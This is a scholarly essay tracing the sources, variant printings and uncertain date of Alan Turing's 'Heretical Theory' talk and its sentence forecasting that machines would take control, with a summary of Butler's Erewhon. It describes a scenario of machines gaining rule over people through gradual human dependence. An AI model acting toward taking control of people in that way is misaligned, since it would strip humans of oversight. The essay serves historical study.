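# Turing's remark that machines would take control: its sources, its date and how AI risk books cite it

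## What Turing wrote and which texts are involved

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science. In 1936 he described an abstract "universal" machine that could do the work of any other computing machine, given the right instructions. This is the principle behind the modern computer. During the Second World War he broke German naval codes. He then designed an electronic computer for the National Physical Laboratory in London, and in 1948 he moved to the University of Manchester as deputy director of its Computing Machine Laboratory. After the war he returned several times to the question of whether a machine could think, in a technical report, in a philosophy journal and on the radio.

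One of Turing's shorter texts on the subject is "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" (the Heretical Theory for short). Books about the risks of advanced AI often quote its last sentence, whose main clause is "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing ends the sentence by referring the reader to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* for how this would happen. Below, "the control sentence" means the whole sentence.

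That wording comes from Turing's selected writings, *The Essential Turing* (2004), which the philosopher Jack Copeland edited; other copies and printings differ from it in places. Turing never published the text. King's College, Cambridge, holds his papers, and its archivists catalogue *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* as a lecture to the "'51 Society" at Manchester. They estimate its date as c. 1951.

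In the British English of Turing's day, "we should have to expect" means "we would have to expect". Turing is drawing a consequence from a supposition, though a modern reader could misread "should" as a recommendation.

### The argument before the control sentence

Most of the Heretical Theory describes the kind of machine that the supposition concerns. Turing begins by questioning the commonplace "You cannot make a machine to think for you". He grants that commercial machines do one narrow job repeatedly. He also grants a harder objection from mathematical logic, that by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, or a similar argument, any machine for settling mathematical questions will fail to answer some that a mathematician could answer. He replies that mathematicians make mistakes, and that this tendency comes with their ability to sometimes find an entirely new method. A machine that may also make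 mistakes could then imitate a human mind closely and occasionally produce something new and interesting.

Such a machine would have to learn. Turing imagines it without hands or feet, communicating by typewriter and spending most of its time on chess, Go and perhaps bridge. A schoolmaster who knows nothing of its inner workings teaches it. The machine keeps a chronological record of everything it has typed, read and played, and indexes to that record. To choose, it looks up features of the present situation in the indexes, finds what it did in similar situations and how well that turned out, and acts accordingly. The schoolmaster has two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, to mark an outcome as good or bad. Late in its education, the machine might examine its own rules for choosing and work out better ones.

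Turing adds a tape of random digits, half of them 0 and half 1, which the machine uses to make choices, so its experiences no longer completely determine its behaviour. The tape would also be useful in experiments, because the experimenter could "fake" the digits at, say, ten chosen points and so steer the machine's development. Ten two-way choices have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, so about one unsteered machine in 1,024 would make the same ten choices by chance. Turing estimates that about that proportion, or more, would develop as far as the steered one, though he warns that "degree of development" is too subjective for an exact statement.

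Only then, in the final paragraph, does he ask what would follow from building machines like these. The reasoning takes up a few sentences:

1. Assume, for the sake of argument, that the machines are a genuine possibility.
2. Building them would meet great opposition, unless religious toleration has advanced a long way since Galileo. Intellectuals would oppose it too, for fear of losing their jobs.
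3. The intellectuals would probably be wrong about the jobs. They would have plenty to do in trying to understand the machines and in keeping their own intelligence up to the machines' standard.
4. That standard would be hard to meet, because machine thinking, once started, would probably soon outstrip human powers, which Turing calls "feeble".
5. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other.
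6. At some stage, therefore, people would have to expect them to take control.

Turing's conclusion depends on the fourth and fifth steps, not on the remarks about opposition and jobs. Those remarks describe how people would react, and they introduce his comparison between human and machine intelligence. Turing says only that the fourth step "seems probable". The fifth gives a reason why the gap should keep widening. A human thinker's education ends when the thinker dies, whereas a machine of the kind Turing has just described would keep its record and indexes indefinitely, and could learn from other machines as well as from a schoolmaster.

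The sixth step does not follow from the fifth, because machines could be cleverer than people without controlling them. Turing does not explain how the machines would take control or why they would want to, and refers to Butler instead. The machines he describes have no hands and play board games. He also gives no date, and "at some stage" could mean decades or centuries.

### Butler's *Erewhon*

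Samuel Butler, an English writer who had farmed sheep in New Zealand as a young man, published *Erewhon* at the end of March 1872. Its narrator, a young man working on a sheep station in a distant colony, crosses a mountain range and finds a country that reverses Victorian customs. It treats illness as a crime, for example, and its universities teach unreason. The country also has almost no machinery. Some five hundred years before his visit, the Erewhonians fought a civil war over machines, which is said to have killed half the population, and the party that wanted to destroy the machines won.

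An antiquary gives the narrator a copy of the treatise that started the revolution, and the narrator's translation fills three chapters under the title "The Book of the Machines". An unnamed Erewhonian wrote the treatise. He points out that the earth once held no consciousness, and that an observer of the hot, bare planet would have thought consciousness impossible. He concludes that nobody can rule out a new kind of mind arising from machines. He fears the speed at which machines are changing rather than any existing machine, since no class of living beings has ever developed so fast.

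The treatise then considers the objection that machines exist only to serve and die out when they stop being useful. Its writer answers that a servant can become a master by steps too small to notice. He argues that people already depend on machines so heavily that, if they lost them all and the knowledge to make more, the race would be extinct in six weeks. Nations and firms that neglect their machines lose out to those that improve them, so competition drives people to spend their lives breeding better ones. Machines, he writes, "serve that they may rule." To the objection that machines cannot reproduce, he replies that red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, and machines need people in the same way.

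The treatise's writer expects machines to enslave people so gradually that human wishes and the machines' needs never openly clash. He expects most people to accept this in return for cheaper food and clothing. They would live with machines as horses and dogs live with people, perhaps quite comfortably. He finds this intolerable and calls for destroying the last three hundred years of inventions. A rival author argues that machines are only extra limbs, detached from the body, but he loses the debate. The Erewhonians settle on 271 years after several years of wrangling over whether to spare a washerwoman's mangle.

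In *Erewhon* the machines never take control. Their rule is forecast in a book within the book, and the people who believe the forecast act to stop it from coming true. Readers also cannot assume that Butler believed it himself. In the preface to the second edition, he denied that he meant the machine chapters to make Darwin's theory look absurd, as some reviewers had thought. He hinted that he was targeting another book for the same "specious misuse of analogy" that his own chapters exemplified.

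Turing's reference can therefore be read in a weaker or a stronger way. On the weaker reading, he only credits Butler with the idea of machines in charge. On the stronger, he means that machines would take charge in the way the treatise describes, through human dependence and without a fight, which would fill the gap in his own argument. His wording, "in the way that is mentioned in", slightly favours the stronger reading because it refers to a way, but the sentences before it favour the weaker one because they concern intelligence and never mention dependence. The Erewhonian writer does share one detail with Turing, since he also imagines machines that hear one another without human help and have a language as intricate as ours.

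In the bibliography of his 1950 paper in the journal *Mind*, Turing dated Butler's *Erewhon* to 1865 instead of 1872. By 1865 Butler had published forerunners of the novel's machine chapters: "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper on 13 June 1863, and an enlarged version, "The Mechanical Creation", in a London paper on 1 July 1865. The second may explain Turing's error, though nothing in his bibliography confirms this. He cited chapters 23 to 25 of the novel itself, which matches the numbering of "The Book of the Machines" in the revised edition of 1901.

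### Five texts that are easy to confuse

The *Mind* paper is one of four other texts, written by Turing or featuring him, that readers can mistake for the Heretical Theory. "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", as the paper is titled, proposed what people now call the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in a typed conversation. Two years earlier, in 1948, Turing wrote a report called "Intelligent Machinery" for the National Physical Laboratory. The title of the Heretical Theory begins with the same two words, but it is a separate and much shorter work. It takes up four pages in *The Essential Turing*, while the report takes up more than twenty.

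The remaining two are broadcasts. Turing's *Can digital computers think?* (1951) is the typescript of a talk he gave alone on the BBC's Third Programme, a radio network for serious talk and music. It was the second lecture in a series on automatic calculating machines. Newman, Turing and colleagues' *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952) is a discussion broadcast on the same network the following January. The other speakers were the mathematician Max Newman, who had brought Turing to Manchester; the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who doubted that machines could think; and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who moderated.

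| Short name | Full title | Date | Kind of text | First publication in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1948 report | "Intelligent Machinery" | 1948 | Technical report for the National Physical Laboratory | Late 1960s, after Turing's death |
| The *Mind* paper | "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" | October 1950 | Article in a philosophy journal | *Mind*, October 1950 |
| The Heretical Theory | "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" | "c. 1951" in the archive's catalogue | Talk, reportedly to the Fifty-One Society in Manchester | 1959, in Sara Turing's biography of her son |
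| The May 1951 talk | "Can Digital Computers Think?" | 15 May 1951, repeated 3 July | BBC radio talk by Turing alone | 1999, in an edition by Copeland |
| The January 1952 discussion | "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?" | Recorded 10 January 1952, broadcast 14 and 23 January | BBC radio discussion among four men | 1999, in the same edition |

Only the *Mind* paper appeared in print during Turing's lifetime. The May 1951 talk and the January 1952 discussion were broadcast on radio, and their broadcast dates are not in doubt. The Heretical Theory may have been broadcast too. In his introduction to the text, Copeland states that Turing gave it on The Fifty-One Society (also written the '51 Society), a discussion programme that the BBC made in Manchester, with a guest's talk followed by a panel. Copeland gives no date for the broadcast.

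Turing's sentence about machines taking control appears only in the Heretical Theory, a text of four pages. Later authors disagree about when he produced it, whether he wrote it in an essay, read it to an audience or said it on the BBC, and exactly which words he used. The question is how these disagreements arose.

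## The typescripts and the printed versions

The disagreement about Turing's exact words is the easiest of these to examine, because typed copies of the Heretical Theory survive and editors have printed it several times since his death. Most differences between the copies involve only a word or a single letter. The one larger difference, two sentences before the control sentence, can show which printing a later author quoted from.

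### The copies at King's College

King's College keeps two versions of Turing's *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* in an envelope with the reference AMT/B/4, which holds sixteen sheets. One version is a typescript with pages numbered 1 to 10, and the other is a carbon copy with pages numbered 96 to 101. A folder with the reference AMT/B/20 contains another typescript of the text, six sheets long.

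These page counts suggest that somebody typed the text at least twice. It is about 2,200 words long, so the ten-page version has roughly 220 words to a page and the six-page carbon roughly 370. A carbon has the same layout as its top sheet, so this one cannot be a copy of the ten-page version. It could be a copy of the six sheets in AMT/B/20, but the archivists do not connect the two, and the only evidence is that both have six pages.

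The archive's records do not show that any of these copies came from Turing himself. According to *The Papers of Alan Mathison Turing*, The National Archives' description of the whole King's collection, the A. M. Turing Trust assembled the contents of AMT/B/4. The Trust is an educational charity dating from 1975, more than twenty years after Turing died. AMT/B/20 belongs to a group of papers that the college gathered from various sources between 1984 and 1996. The history of Turing's unpublished scientific manuscripts is clearer, because he left them in his will to Robin Gandy, a logician whose doctoral thesis he had supervised.

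Copeland took the text in *The Essential Turing* from a typescript in AMT/B/4 that somebody had marked "Typist's Typescript". In his note on the source, he does not specify whether this is the ten-page version or the carbon. Somebody had added the words "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say" by hand in the typescript's last paragraph and written "Inserted from Turing's Typescript" in the margin. Copeland does not identify the handwriting.

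The marginal note is the best evidence of how the copies are related. The annotator had two typescripts, believed that one was Turing's own and the other a typist's, and restored the ten words missing from the typist's copy. Turing could have added the words to his own copy after the typist had finished, but the typist more likely missed them, because without them the sentence would read "plenty to do, i.e. in trying to keep", with nothing for "i.e." to explain.

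Turing's own typescript of the Heretical Theory may be lost, or it may be among the surviving copies without anyone having identified it as his. It could be the other version in the same envelope, which would explain why somebody would label one of the two as the typist's. But Copeland had access to the envelope and would surely have preferred to print from Turing's own typescript, as he did for the May 1951 talk, where he used one with corrections in Turing's hand. The archivists note Turing's handwriting on that talk but not on any copy of the Heretical Theory.

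The obvious candidates for the annotator are Gandy and Turing's mother, Sara Turing. Gandy wrote "Turing's typed draft" on the first page of a typescript of Turing's 1948 report, *Intelligent machinery*, which is the same kind of label as "Typist's Typescript". Both candidates handled Turing's broadcasting scripts after his death. Of the two copies of the January 1952 discussion by Newman and colleagues, one has a note by Sara Turing saying that she is sending it with the BBC's consent, and the other has a request to return it to Gandy.

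It is also unclear when the typist made the copy. Turing may have wanted a clean copy to speak from, or somebody may have ordered one after his death. His mother's collection of his letters includes typed copies of several he had sent to other people, so later copies of his writings did exist. If the "Typist's Typescript" was also made after his death, Turing never saw the copy on which the standard edition of his text is based.

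### The page numbers 96 to 101

The carbon is six pages long but its numbering starts at 96, so it probably once belonged to something longer. That may have been a binder that Sara Turing kept, which survives at King's with a title in her handwriting. The binder holds a typescript copy of the *Mind* paper, Turing's *Computing machinery and intelligence* (1950), with its pages numbered both 2 to 40 and 146 to 184. Somebody evidently numbered the paper as part of a sequence at least 184 pages long. The Heretical Theory, on pages 96 to 101, could have come earlier in the same sequence.

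Sara Turing's habits make this plausible. She numbered, annotated and dated Turing's letters to her, and the archivists have preserved her arrangement. Her own *Additional notes on Alan M. Turing and papers relative to him* include carbon copies, so she or someone working for her used carbon paper. She also had some copy of the Heretical Theory, because she was the first to print it.

Other details fit less well. According to the *Supplementary catalogue of papers and correspondence of Alan Mathison Turing FRS* (Alton and Harper, 1985), the binder came to King's from her estate. The carbon came through the Turing Trust, which could have got it from her, though this is not in the archive's description. The carbon also has only one set of numbers, while the *Mind* paper has two.

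If both texts belonged to one sequence, something must have filled the 43 pages between the end of the Heretical Theory on page 101 and the start of the *Mind* paper on page 145. Turing's two broadcasts are natural candidates. The typescript of the May 1951 talk has eight sheets, and the two copies of the January 1952 discussion have 61 in total, so one copy of each would fill 38 or 39 pages, four or five too few. The archivists mention no numbers from a longer sequence on either broadcast, but this is only slight evidence against the idea, because their entries for those two files give no page numbers at all.

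Other explanations are possible. Alton and Harper list correspondence from 1971 and 1972 about a proposed edition of Turing's collected works, and anyone preparing such a volume might have numbered its pages straight through. The carbon could also be left over from the typescript of Sara Turing's biography of her son, which includes the Heretical Theory. The biography's technical chapters are too short to contain the *Mind* paper, so this would not explain the numbers on that paper, but the two sets of numbers may be unrelated.

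The binder is therefore only a conjecture. The British Library has a file called *Turing Trust - location lists of Alan Turing's papers*, which may show where the Trust found the contents of AMT/B/4. If the carbon came from Sara Turing, it may be the copy she printed from, and comparing it with her book would show which of the book's errors were already in the typescript.

### From Sara Turing's biography to *The Essential Turing*

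Turing's mother, Sara, published the Heretical Theory for the first time in 1959, five years after his death. Her biography of him, *Alan M. Turing* (Cambridge: Heffer), includes the whole text on pages 128 to 134. She compiled the book from school reports, copies of his publications and comments by experts. According to Copeland, she "unfortunately incorporated some errors" into the text, but he does not list them or say which copy she used.

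Such errors were not unusual in Turing's shorter works. A paper on checking a large computer program, which he gave at a Cambridge conference in 1949, appeared with so many transcription errors that two computer scientists published a corrected version in 1984. Sara Turing may also have changed some words on purpose. She actively edited her son's papers, and Alton and Harper describe a letter of condolence from which she had deleted much of the text, including the signature. However, there is no direct evidence that she reworded her son's argument, which would be a much more serious change than removing private matter from a letter.

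The biography was out of print for many years. Cambridge University Press reissued it in 2012, the centenary of Turing's birth, with a foreword by the logician Martin Davis and a memoir by Turing's brother John. The reissue has different page numbers. Its chapter on computing machinery ends by page 132, and the next chapter, on Turing's biological theory, begins on page 133. An author who cites pages 128 to 134 for the Heretical Theory is therefore using the 1959 edition or copying a reference from someone who used it.

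The next known printing of Turing's text was in 1996, on pages 256 to 260 of *Philosophia Mathematica*, a journal for the philosophy of mathematics. The editors introduced it as a "posthumous essay" and made it the first item in an occasional feature for documents that were hard to obtain. It was indeed hard to obtain, since the only earlier printing was in a biography that was 37 years old. The editors gave no date or occasion for the text, so a reader who came across the Heretical Theory in this journal would have had no reason to think that Turing had delivered it as a talk.

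The journal did not name its source either, but it probably reprinted the text from Sara Turing's 1959 book. That book is the only earlier printing known, and the journal's copyright notice, in the name of P. N. Furbank for the Turing estate, contains the words "Reprinted with permission". The journal's text also lacks the ten words that the annotator restored from Turing's typescript, so its editors cannot have been following the corrected copy at King's closely. But "reprinted" is standard wording in such notices, and the editors could have worked from some other typescript. A check of Sara Turing's book would settle the question by showing whether it has the journal's unusual wording where the ten words are missing.

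Even if the journal followed the book, it may not have followed it exactly. The journal's text appears to have several misprints, such as "Fermant's last theorem", "propably" and "mistken". Some of these may go back to 1959, but a typesetter could easily have introduced them in 1996. The typesetter could also have made changes that are not obvious misspellings, so a small difference between the journal and Copeland's edition is not necessarily one of the errors that Copeland found in the biography.

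Copeland's edition first appeared as *A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts on Machine Intelligence by Alan Turing*, a chapter in *Machine Intelligence 15*, part of a long-running series on artificial intelligence. The title evidently counts the Heretical Theory as the lecture. The online bibliography dblp dates the chapter to 1995, while Copeland dates the volume to 1999. The later year is more likely to be right, because King's College has a typescript of the chapter in a file of Copeland's papers, *Alan Turing* (1997–1998). The date matters because the journal's editors could have used Copeland's corrected text in 1996 only if his edition had already appeared.

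*The Essential Turing* reprinted the edition in 2004 and brought it to a much wider audience. Copeland describes it as the same edition, so the 1999 and 2004 printings count as one text here. In this edition, unlike the earlier printings, he names the typescript he used, prints the handwritten words in square brackets and explains in a footnote where they came from, so readers can tell the typed words from the later additions. King's College has also put images of the Turing papers online, so a recent author could have taken the wording directly from a typescript.

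### Where the printings differ

The table compares the 1996 text with Copeland's edition. It leaves out punctuation, capital letters and obvious misprints.

| Passage | *Philosophia Mathematica* (1996) | Copeland's edition (1999, 2004) |
|---|---|---|
| The reply needed for machines that test proofs | "a more subtle kind of argument" | "a more subtle argument" |
| What training could turn a simple machine into | "much more elaborate" | "more elaborate" |
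| The machine's lack of bodily wants | "not desiring to smoke" | "nor desiring to smoke" |
| The contents of the machine's memory | "These would be listed" | "This would be listed" |
| One of the indexes the machine might keep | "patterns of men or parts of a GO board" | "patterns of men on parts of a GO board" |
| Why crude rules may be good enough | "the choice rules" | "the choice [of] rules" |
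| The work left for intellectuals | "plenty to do in trying, say, to keep" | "plenty to do," then the ten handwritten words, then "i.e. in trying to keep" |
| The control sentence | Same words, *Erewhon* without quotation marks | Same words, "Erewhon" in quotation marks |

In the passage about Go, Copeland's reading, "on", is clearly right. The "men" are the pieces, and Turing is suggesting that the machine could keep an index of the arrangements it had met on parts of the board. "Patterns of men or parts" makes little sense, and a typist or typesetter could easily mistake "on" for "or". "Nor desiring" and "not desiring" also differ by one letter, but either of those readings is possible.

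In one place the 1996 text is closer to the typescript than Copeland's is. Copeland prints "the crudeness of the choice [of] rules" and explains that words in square brackets are not in the typescript, so the typescript reads "the choice rules", as the journal does. Copeland evidently thought that "of" had been left out, but he may have been wrong, since "choice rules" can mean rules for making choices, which Turing has been discussing. An author who quotes the phrase as "the choice of rules" has probably copied Copeland and removed the brackets.

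The extra words in the 1996 text, "kind of" and "much", are harder to explain. People copying a text leave words out more often than they add them. The typist behind Copeland's edition probably left out ten words in one place and could have left out these three as well, in which case they would be Turing's. But the 1996 text would then have to descend from a copy that had these three words and still lacked the ten. Alternatively, somebody may have edited the prose before it was printed. The change from "This would be listed" to "These would be listed" looks like such an edit, since the previous sentence mentions statements, moves and cards. Neither explanation is certain, and the argument is the same either way.

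In the passage about the intellectuals, however, the two texts disagree about what Turing said. In Copeland's edition, the ten words and the "i.e." after them equate understanding the machines with keeping up with them. Nothing in the 1996 text suggests that people would struggle to understand the machines, and keeping up is only an example of what there would be to do, because "say" there means "for instance".

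The 1996 wording looks like an attempt to repair the typist's sentence. An editor who didn't have Turing's own typescript and was puzzled by the stray "i.e." in the typist's copy could have replaced it with "say" and moved it two words later. That would produce exactly the journal's wording, "plenty to do in trying, say, to keep". Turing's full sentence is a much less likely source, since an editor who had the ten words would have had no reason to remove them.

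If that is right, the 1996 text goes back to the typist's copy before anyone corrected it, or to another copy with the same gap. If the journal took its wording from Sara Turing's book, she or her publisher made the repair in or before 1959, and the annotator probably compared the two typescripts too late for the book or without her knowledge. In that case, Gandy would be a likelier annotator than Sara Turing.

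### What a quotation reveals about its source

The wording of the passage about the intellectuals helps show which text a later author used. A quotation with "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say" comes from Copeland's edition, something that copies it, or the corrected typescript. One with "in trying, say, to keep" comes from the 1996 text or a related text, and the 1959 biography is probably one of these. One with "i.e. in trying to keep" but without the ten words about the machines may come from an uncorrected typescript. More likely, the author used Copeland's edition and left out the words in square brackets, thinking they were not Turing's.

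The test works only on quotations that begin before "it seems probable that once the machine thinking method had started", because the two printings have the same words from there to the end of the text. It can't identify the source if an author quotes only the control sentence. The formatting of *Erewhon* doesn't help either, because publishers routinely change quotation marks to italics to suit their own style. In these cases, the page numbers in a footnote are better evidence: 472 to 475 for *The Essential Turing*, 256 to 260 for the journal and 128 to 134 for the 1959 biography.

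A match in wording also shows only where the author got the words, and the date and occasion may have come from somewhere else. Fermat's Library, a website that publishes annotated papers, has a copy of the 1996 text with notes that describe it as a presentation Turing gave on BBC radio in 1951. An author who relied on that page would quote the words of one printing and add a history that the printing does not contain. Anthologies and websites that copy one of the printings can mix sources in the same way, so a match identifies a group of texts that share the wording rather than a particular book.

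The journal and Copeland's edition print the control sentence in the same words, including "At some stage therefore", without commas around "therefore", and "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The 1959 text very probably has the same words. If the journal reprinted the 1959 text, that text could differ from Copeland's edition here only if the journal's editors had changed the sentence and happened to arrive at the typist's wording. If the journal used a typescript instead, its agreement with Copeland's edition is not evidence of the 1959 wording, and Sara Turing or her printer could have made an error.

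When a later book words the control sentence differently, the change probably originated in that book or in a source it copied. The added commas don't change the meaning. Dropping "have to", which turns the clause into "we should expect the machines to take control", is more serious because it makes "should" even easier to misread as a recommendation. Neither the 1996 text nor Copeland's edition has that wording.

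## When and where the text was delivered

Turing most likely read the Heretical Theory to the Fifty-One Society, a BBC radio programme from Manchester, between 1951 and his death on 7 June 1954. The usual date of 1951 is a reasonable guess. The BBC probably broadcast the talk, but nobody seems to have found a listing, contract or BBC script that would prove it.

The setting affects how to interpret Turing's remark that machines would take control. If the BBC broadcast the text, he was willing to say this to the general public. If he read it to a private club, he may not have wanted it to reach a wider audience, since he never published it.

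### The archivists' date

King's College's archivists identify Turing's text as the '51 Society lecture and date it "c. 1951" in their entries for both AMT/B/4 and AMT/B/20. The entries cross-reference each other, so the archivists probably made one judgement and recorded it twice. They do not mention the BBC in either entry.

They also do not explain how they knew the occasion. Somebody may have written it on a typescript, or whoever gave the papers to the college may have told them. The "c.", for *circa*, means that they had no exact date, and they may have taken the year from the Society's name. If so, the date is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Society kept its name for years and Turing could have given the talk in 1953, for example.

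### What the Fifty-One Society was

The programme that Copeland describes in his introduction to Turing's text ran for several years on the BBC's Home Service and was named after the year it first aired. Regular panel members included Newman, the philosopher Michael Polanyi and Peter Hilton, a younger mathematician in Newman's department. Hilton had also worked with Turing and Newman at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. If Turing spoke on the programme, he could therefore have faced two mathematicians who knew him well.

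Wolfson College's *National Superiority and Inferiority*, a catalogue entry for a later edition of *The Fifty-One Society* from 1958, confirms that the series existed. The Oxford college lists the edition with the broadcasts of the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. The BBC recorded the 45-minute programme on 18 March and broadcast it on 26 March at 9.15 pm, on the Home Service in the North Region. Niel Pearson presented it and Kenneth Brown produced it.

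The Home Service was a national network, but the BBC's regions replaced parts of its schedule with their own programmes, so listeners in London would normally have heard something else while the North heard *The Fifty-One Society*. A regional programme on the Home Service could still have reached more people than a national one on the Third Programme, which carried the two broadcasts Turing certainly made. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016), a history of early BBC programmes about machine intelligence, gives the BBC's 1949 estimates of how listeners divided between its three networks. The Home Service had 39% and the Third Programme had 1%.

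The length of the Heretical Theory suits a programme of this kind. Its 2,200 words would take about 15 to 17 minutes to read aloud at an ordinary pace of 130 to 150 words a minute, leaving almost half an hour for the panel in a 45-minute programme. However, the editions of the early 1950s may have been shorter than the one in 1958, and a 15-minute talk would have suited a club just as well.

The archivists' "lecture" and Copeland's radio presentation may well be the same event. The BBC presented its programme as a society, with regular members and a visiting speaker, so anyone who knew only the name would have called Turing's talk a lecture to the '51 Society. People also called radio talks "lectures". Both Copeland and Sara Turing use the word for the May 1951 talk, which the BBC certainly broadcast.

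It is also possible that a real club called the '51 Society met in Manchester and that Copeland confused it with the programme. This is unlikely, because two groups in the same city would have had to share an odd name, and neither the archivists' entries nor Copeland's account gives any sign of a separate club. It is harder to rule out that the BBC built its series around an existing group, in which case Turing could have spoken at a meeting that the BBC never recorded.

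### What Peter Hilton vouched for

For his account of the programme, Copeland cites only an interview with Hilton in June 2001, about fifty years after the events. Hilton was a regular member of the panel and so was well placed to remember the series, but it is less clear that he remembered Turing taking part.

The uncertainty comes from where Copeland put his footnote. His introduction to Turing's text first says, without a footnote, that Turing gave the presentation on *The '51 Society*. The reference to Hilton follows the next sentence, which is about the programme's name, its studio and how long it ran. Taken literally, the footnote makes Hilton the source only for these details about the series, not for Turing's presentation on it.

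But Copeland may have meant the footnote to cover more than one sentence. After it, he describes the programme's format and names the regular panel members, again without a reference, and Hilton is the obvious source for these details too. If the footnote covers the sentences after it, it could also cover the one before.

Copeland's own change of mind suggests that Hilton told him something important. In the title of his 1999 edition, he counted the Heretical Theory as a lecture, separate from Turing's two radio broadcasts. By 2004 he was calling it a presentation on the radio. The interview took place between the two, and there are two ways in which it could have led to the change:

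- Hilton remembered Turing's appearance, perhaps because he had been on the panel that evening.
- Hilton only explained that the '51 Society was a radio programme, and Copeland combined this with the archivists' note that Turing had lectured to it.

The second seems somewhat more likely. If Hilton had described sitting on a panel while Turing forecast that machines would take control, Copeland would probably have mentioned it, because it would have been striking and the best evidence for the broadcast. Combining Hilton's explanation with the archivists' note would have been sensible, but it would leave the broadcast without a witness.

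Even if Hilton did remember Turing on the programme, his memory would be better evidence that Turing appeared than of when he did. Hilton took part regularly in a series that ran for years, and he was looking back over half a century. He could also have confused the programme with the January 1952 discussion, in which Newman and Turing both spoke.

Copeland evidently had no broadcasting record for the Heretical Theory, since he dates it only "c. 1951" but gives exact dates for the May 1951 talk and its repeat. A later scholar who cites his edition for the claim that Turing broadcast the text therefore adds no independent evidence.

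The BBC's permission to print the text is weak evidence that it was broadcast. *The Essential Turing* thanks both the BBC and Turing's estate, whereas the 1996 notice in *Philosophia Mathematica* names only the estate's representative. Copeland or his publisher must have thought that the BBC had a claim to the text. The BBC may have checked its files before agreeing, or it may have agreed without looking. The journal's failure to credit the BBC is no stronger as evidence against a broadcast, because its editors may not have known of one.

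### The missing mentions

Several people who described Turing's radio work left out the Heretical Theory. His mother's account is the most important, because she knew the text well enough to publish it. In *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a short chapter in the reissue of her 1959 biography, Sara Turing calls the talk of 15 May 1951 her son's "first broadcast" and then goes straight to the January 1952 discussion. If she had known of a third broadcast, this would have been the natural place to mention it. The chapter's title also seems to separate the broadcasts from "Intelligent Machinery", though she may have meant the subject rather than the text.

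Her account has gaps, however. She lists Newman, Freddie Williams and Maurice Wilkes as the other speakers in the 1951 series, but omits the mathematician Douglas Hartree. She also describes her son's talk as the second in the series, as Copeland does. According to Jones, Hartree and Newman both spoke before Turing, which makes his talk the third. If she could miss one of the five speakers in a national series, she could also have missed a programme the BBC broadcast only in the North. Her description of the May talk as his first broadcast also doesn't rule out a later one.

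The philosopher Diane Proudfoot worked from Turing's radio scripts and quotes the BBC's internal correspondence about him. In *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), she writes that he recorded two talks, both for the Third Programme. Her account is better evidence than his mother's memory, but her subject was the Turing test, which does not come up in the Heretical Theory. She very probably knew that Copeland had described a third appearance, since she is his colleague and he especially thanks her in *The Essential Turing*. She does not argue against it, and may have left it out because it was irrelevant to her subject, because it was not on the Third, or because she had found no record of it.

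Jones's article covers roughly the first decade after the war and draws on transcripts in the BBC Written Archives and talks published in the BBC's magazine *The Listener*. Its appendix lists broadcasts, but Jones calls the list "selective" and includes only programmes by the Talks department, typically about 20 minutes long. A panel discussion for northern listeners could easily fall outside these limits, so a programme's absence from the list is weak evidence that the BBC did not broadcast it.

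The *BBC Year Book 1952*, which reviews the corporation's programmes of 1951, does not mention *The Fifty-One Society* in its paragraph on the North Region, though it does mention a new series called *Viewpoint*, discussions in *Country Window* and a new formula for *Public Enquiry*. *The Fifty-One Society* may have started too late in the year to be included, in which case Turing could not have spoken on it until the last months of 1951. The omission is too little to establish this, because a single paragraph on a whole year of drama, comedy, music, religion and news must have left out many programmes.

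### What BBC records could show

The BBC's online Programme Index is useful for dating Turing's national broadcasts. A BBC listing for 23 January 1952 names him and the other three speakers in the repeat of the January discussion. An equally full entry for *The Fifty-One Society* would establish the date of his appearance on that programme, and the entry for its first edition would show the earliest date on which he could have appeared.

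Regional programmes are harder to trace. A BBC listing for 15 January 1953 gives a summary and a full list of speakers for *What is Work?*, but only one line, under "Regional Variations", for the discussion *How Right Is the Customer?*. That line names the speakers, but prints one name as "Snellimg", almost certainly a mistake for Snelling. A search for Turing's name would miss an entry that misspelled it or gave only the series name.

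The title could cause the same problem. According to Wolfson College, the 1958 edition of *The Fifty-One Society* also went by "The Social Inequality of Nations" and "Stereotypes", but the index uses neither title. The BBC might likewise have listed Turing's talk under a plainer title than "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory".

Even a clear listing would not be quite conclusive. According to a note with the BBC listing for 26 November 1950, the index comes from the *Radio Times*, the BBC's programme magazine, and shows what the BBC had scheduled, which could change. A listing would still be much better evidence than any now available, because last-minute changes were presumably uncommon.

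Scripts and recordings do not always survive. Wolfson College's cataloguers found several transcripts from *The Fifty-One Society* at the BBC Written Archives, but none for the 1958 edition, either there or in the programme file, so Henry Hardy had to make one from a tape. Nobody doubts that the BBC broadcast that edition, so a missing script for Turing's talk would not show that he never gave it. The Aperiodical's *I’ve re-recorded Alan Turing’s “Can Computers Think?” radio broadcasts* (2018) points out that all the recordings of Turing are gone, so a tape cannot help in his case.

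The BBC's letters and payment records may be more useful than its scripts. Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum that the BBC paid Turing 20 guineas, plus his train fare and hotel, for the January 1952 discussion. If he appeared on *The Fifty-One Society*, there might be a similar record under his name or in the file for the series. Proudfoot describes the Written Archives as only partly catalogued, so a document could be there without appearing in any search.

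### Clues in the text

Turing does not mention a date, an audience, a panel or the Fifty-One Society in the Heretical Theory, and he does not greet listeners. He calls the text "this paper" in the first paragraph.

The word "paper" is weak evidence that Turing delivered the text at a club or an academic meeting rather than in a radio studio. Speakers commonly read papers aloud, and broadcasters of the time read from scripts even in discussions, as Proudfoot notes of the January 1952 programme. Turing may also have written the text for another purpose and reused it.

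His examples are a better argument against a radio broadcast. He refers to *Principia Mathematica*, a work of formal logic, without explaining what it is, and he relies on "Gödel's famous theorem" after only a brief account of its consequence. Newman and Hilton would have needed no more than that, but most people listening to the Home Service in the North would not have followed, and a producer would probably have asked for changes.

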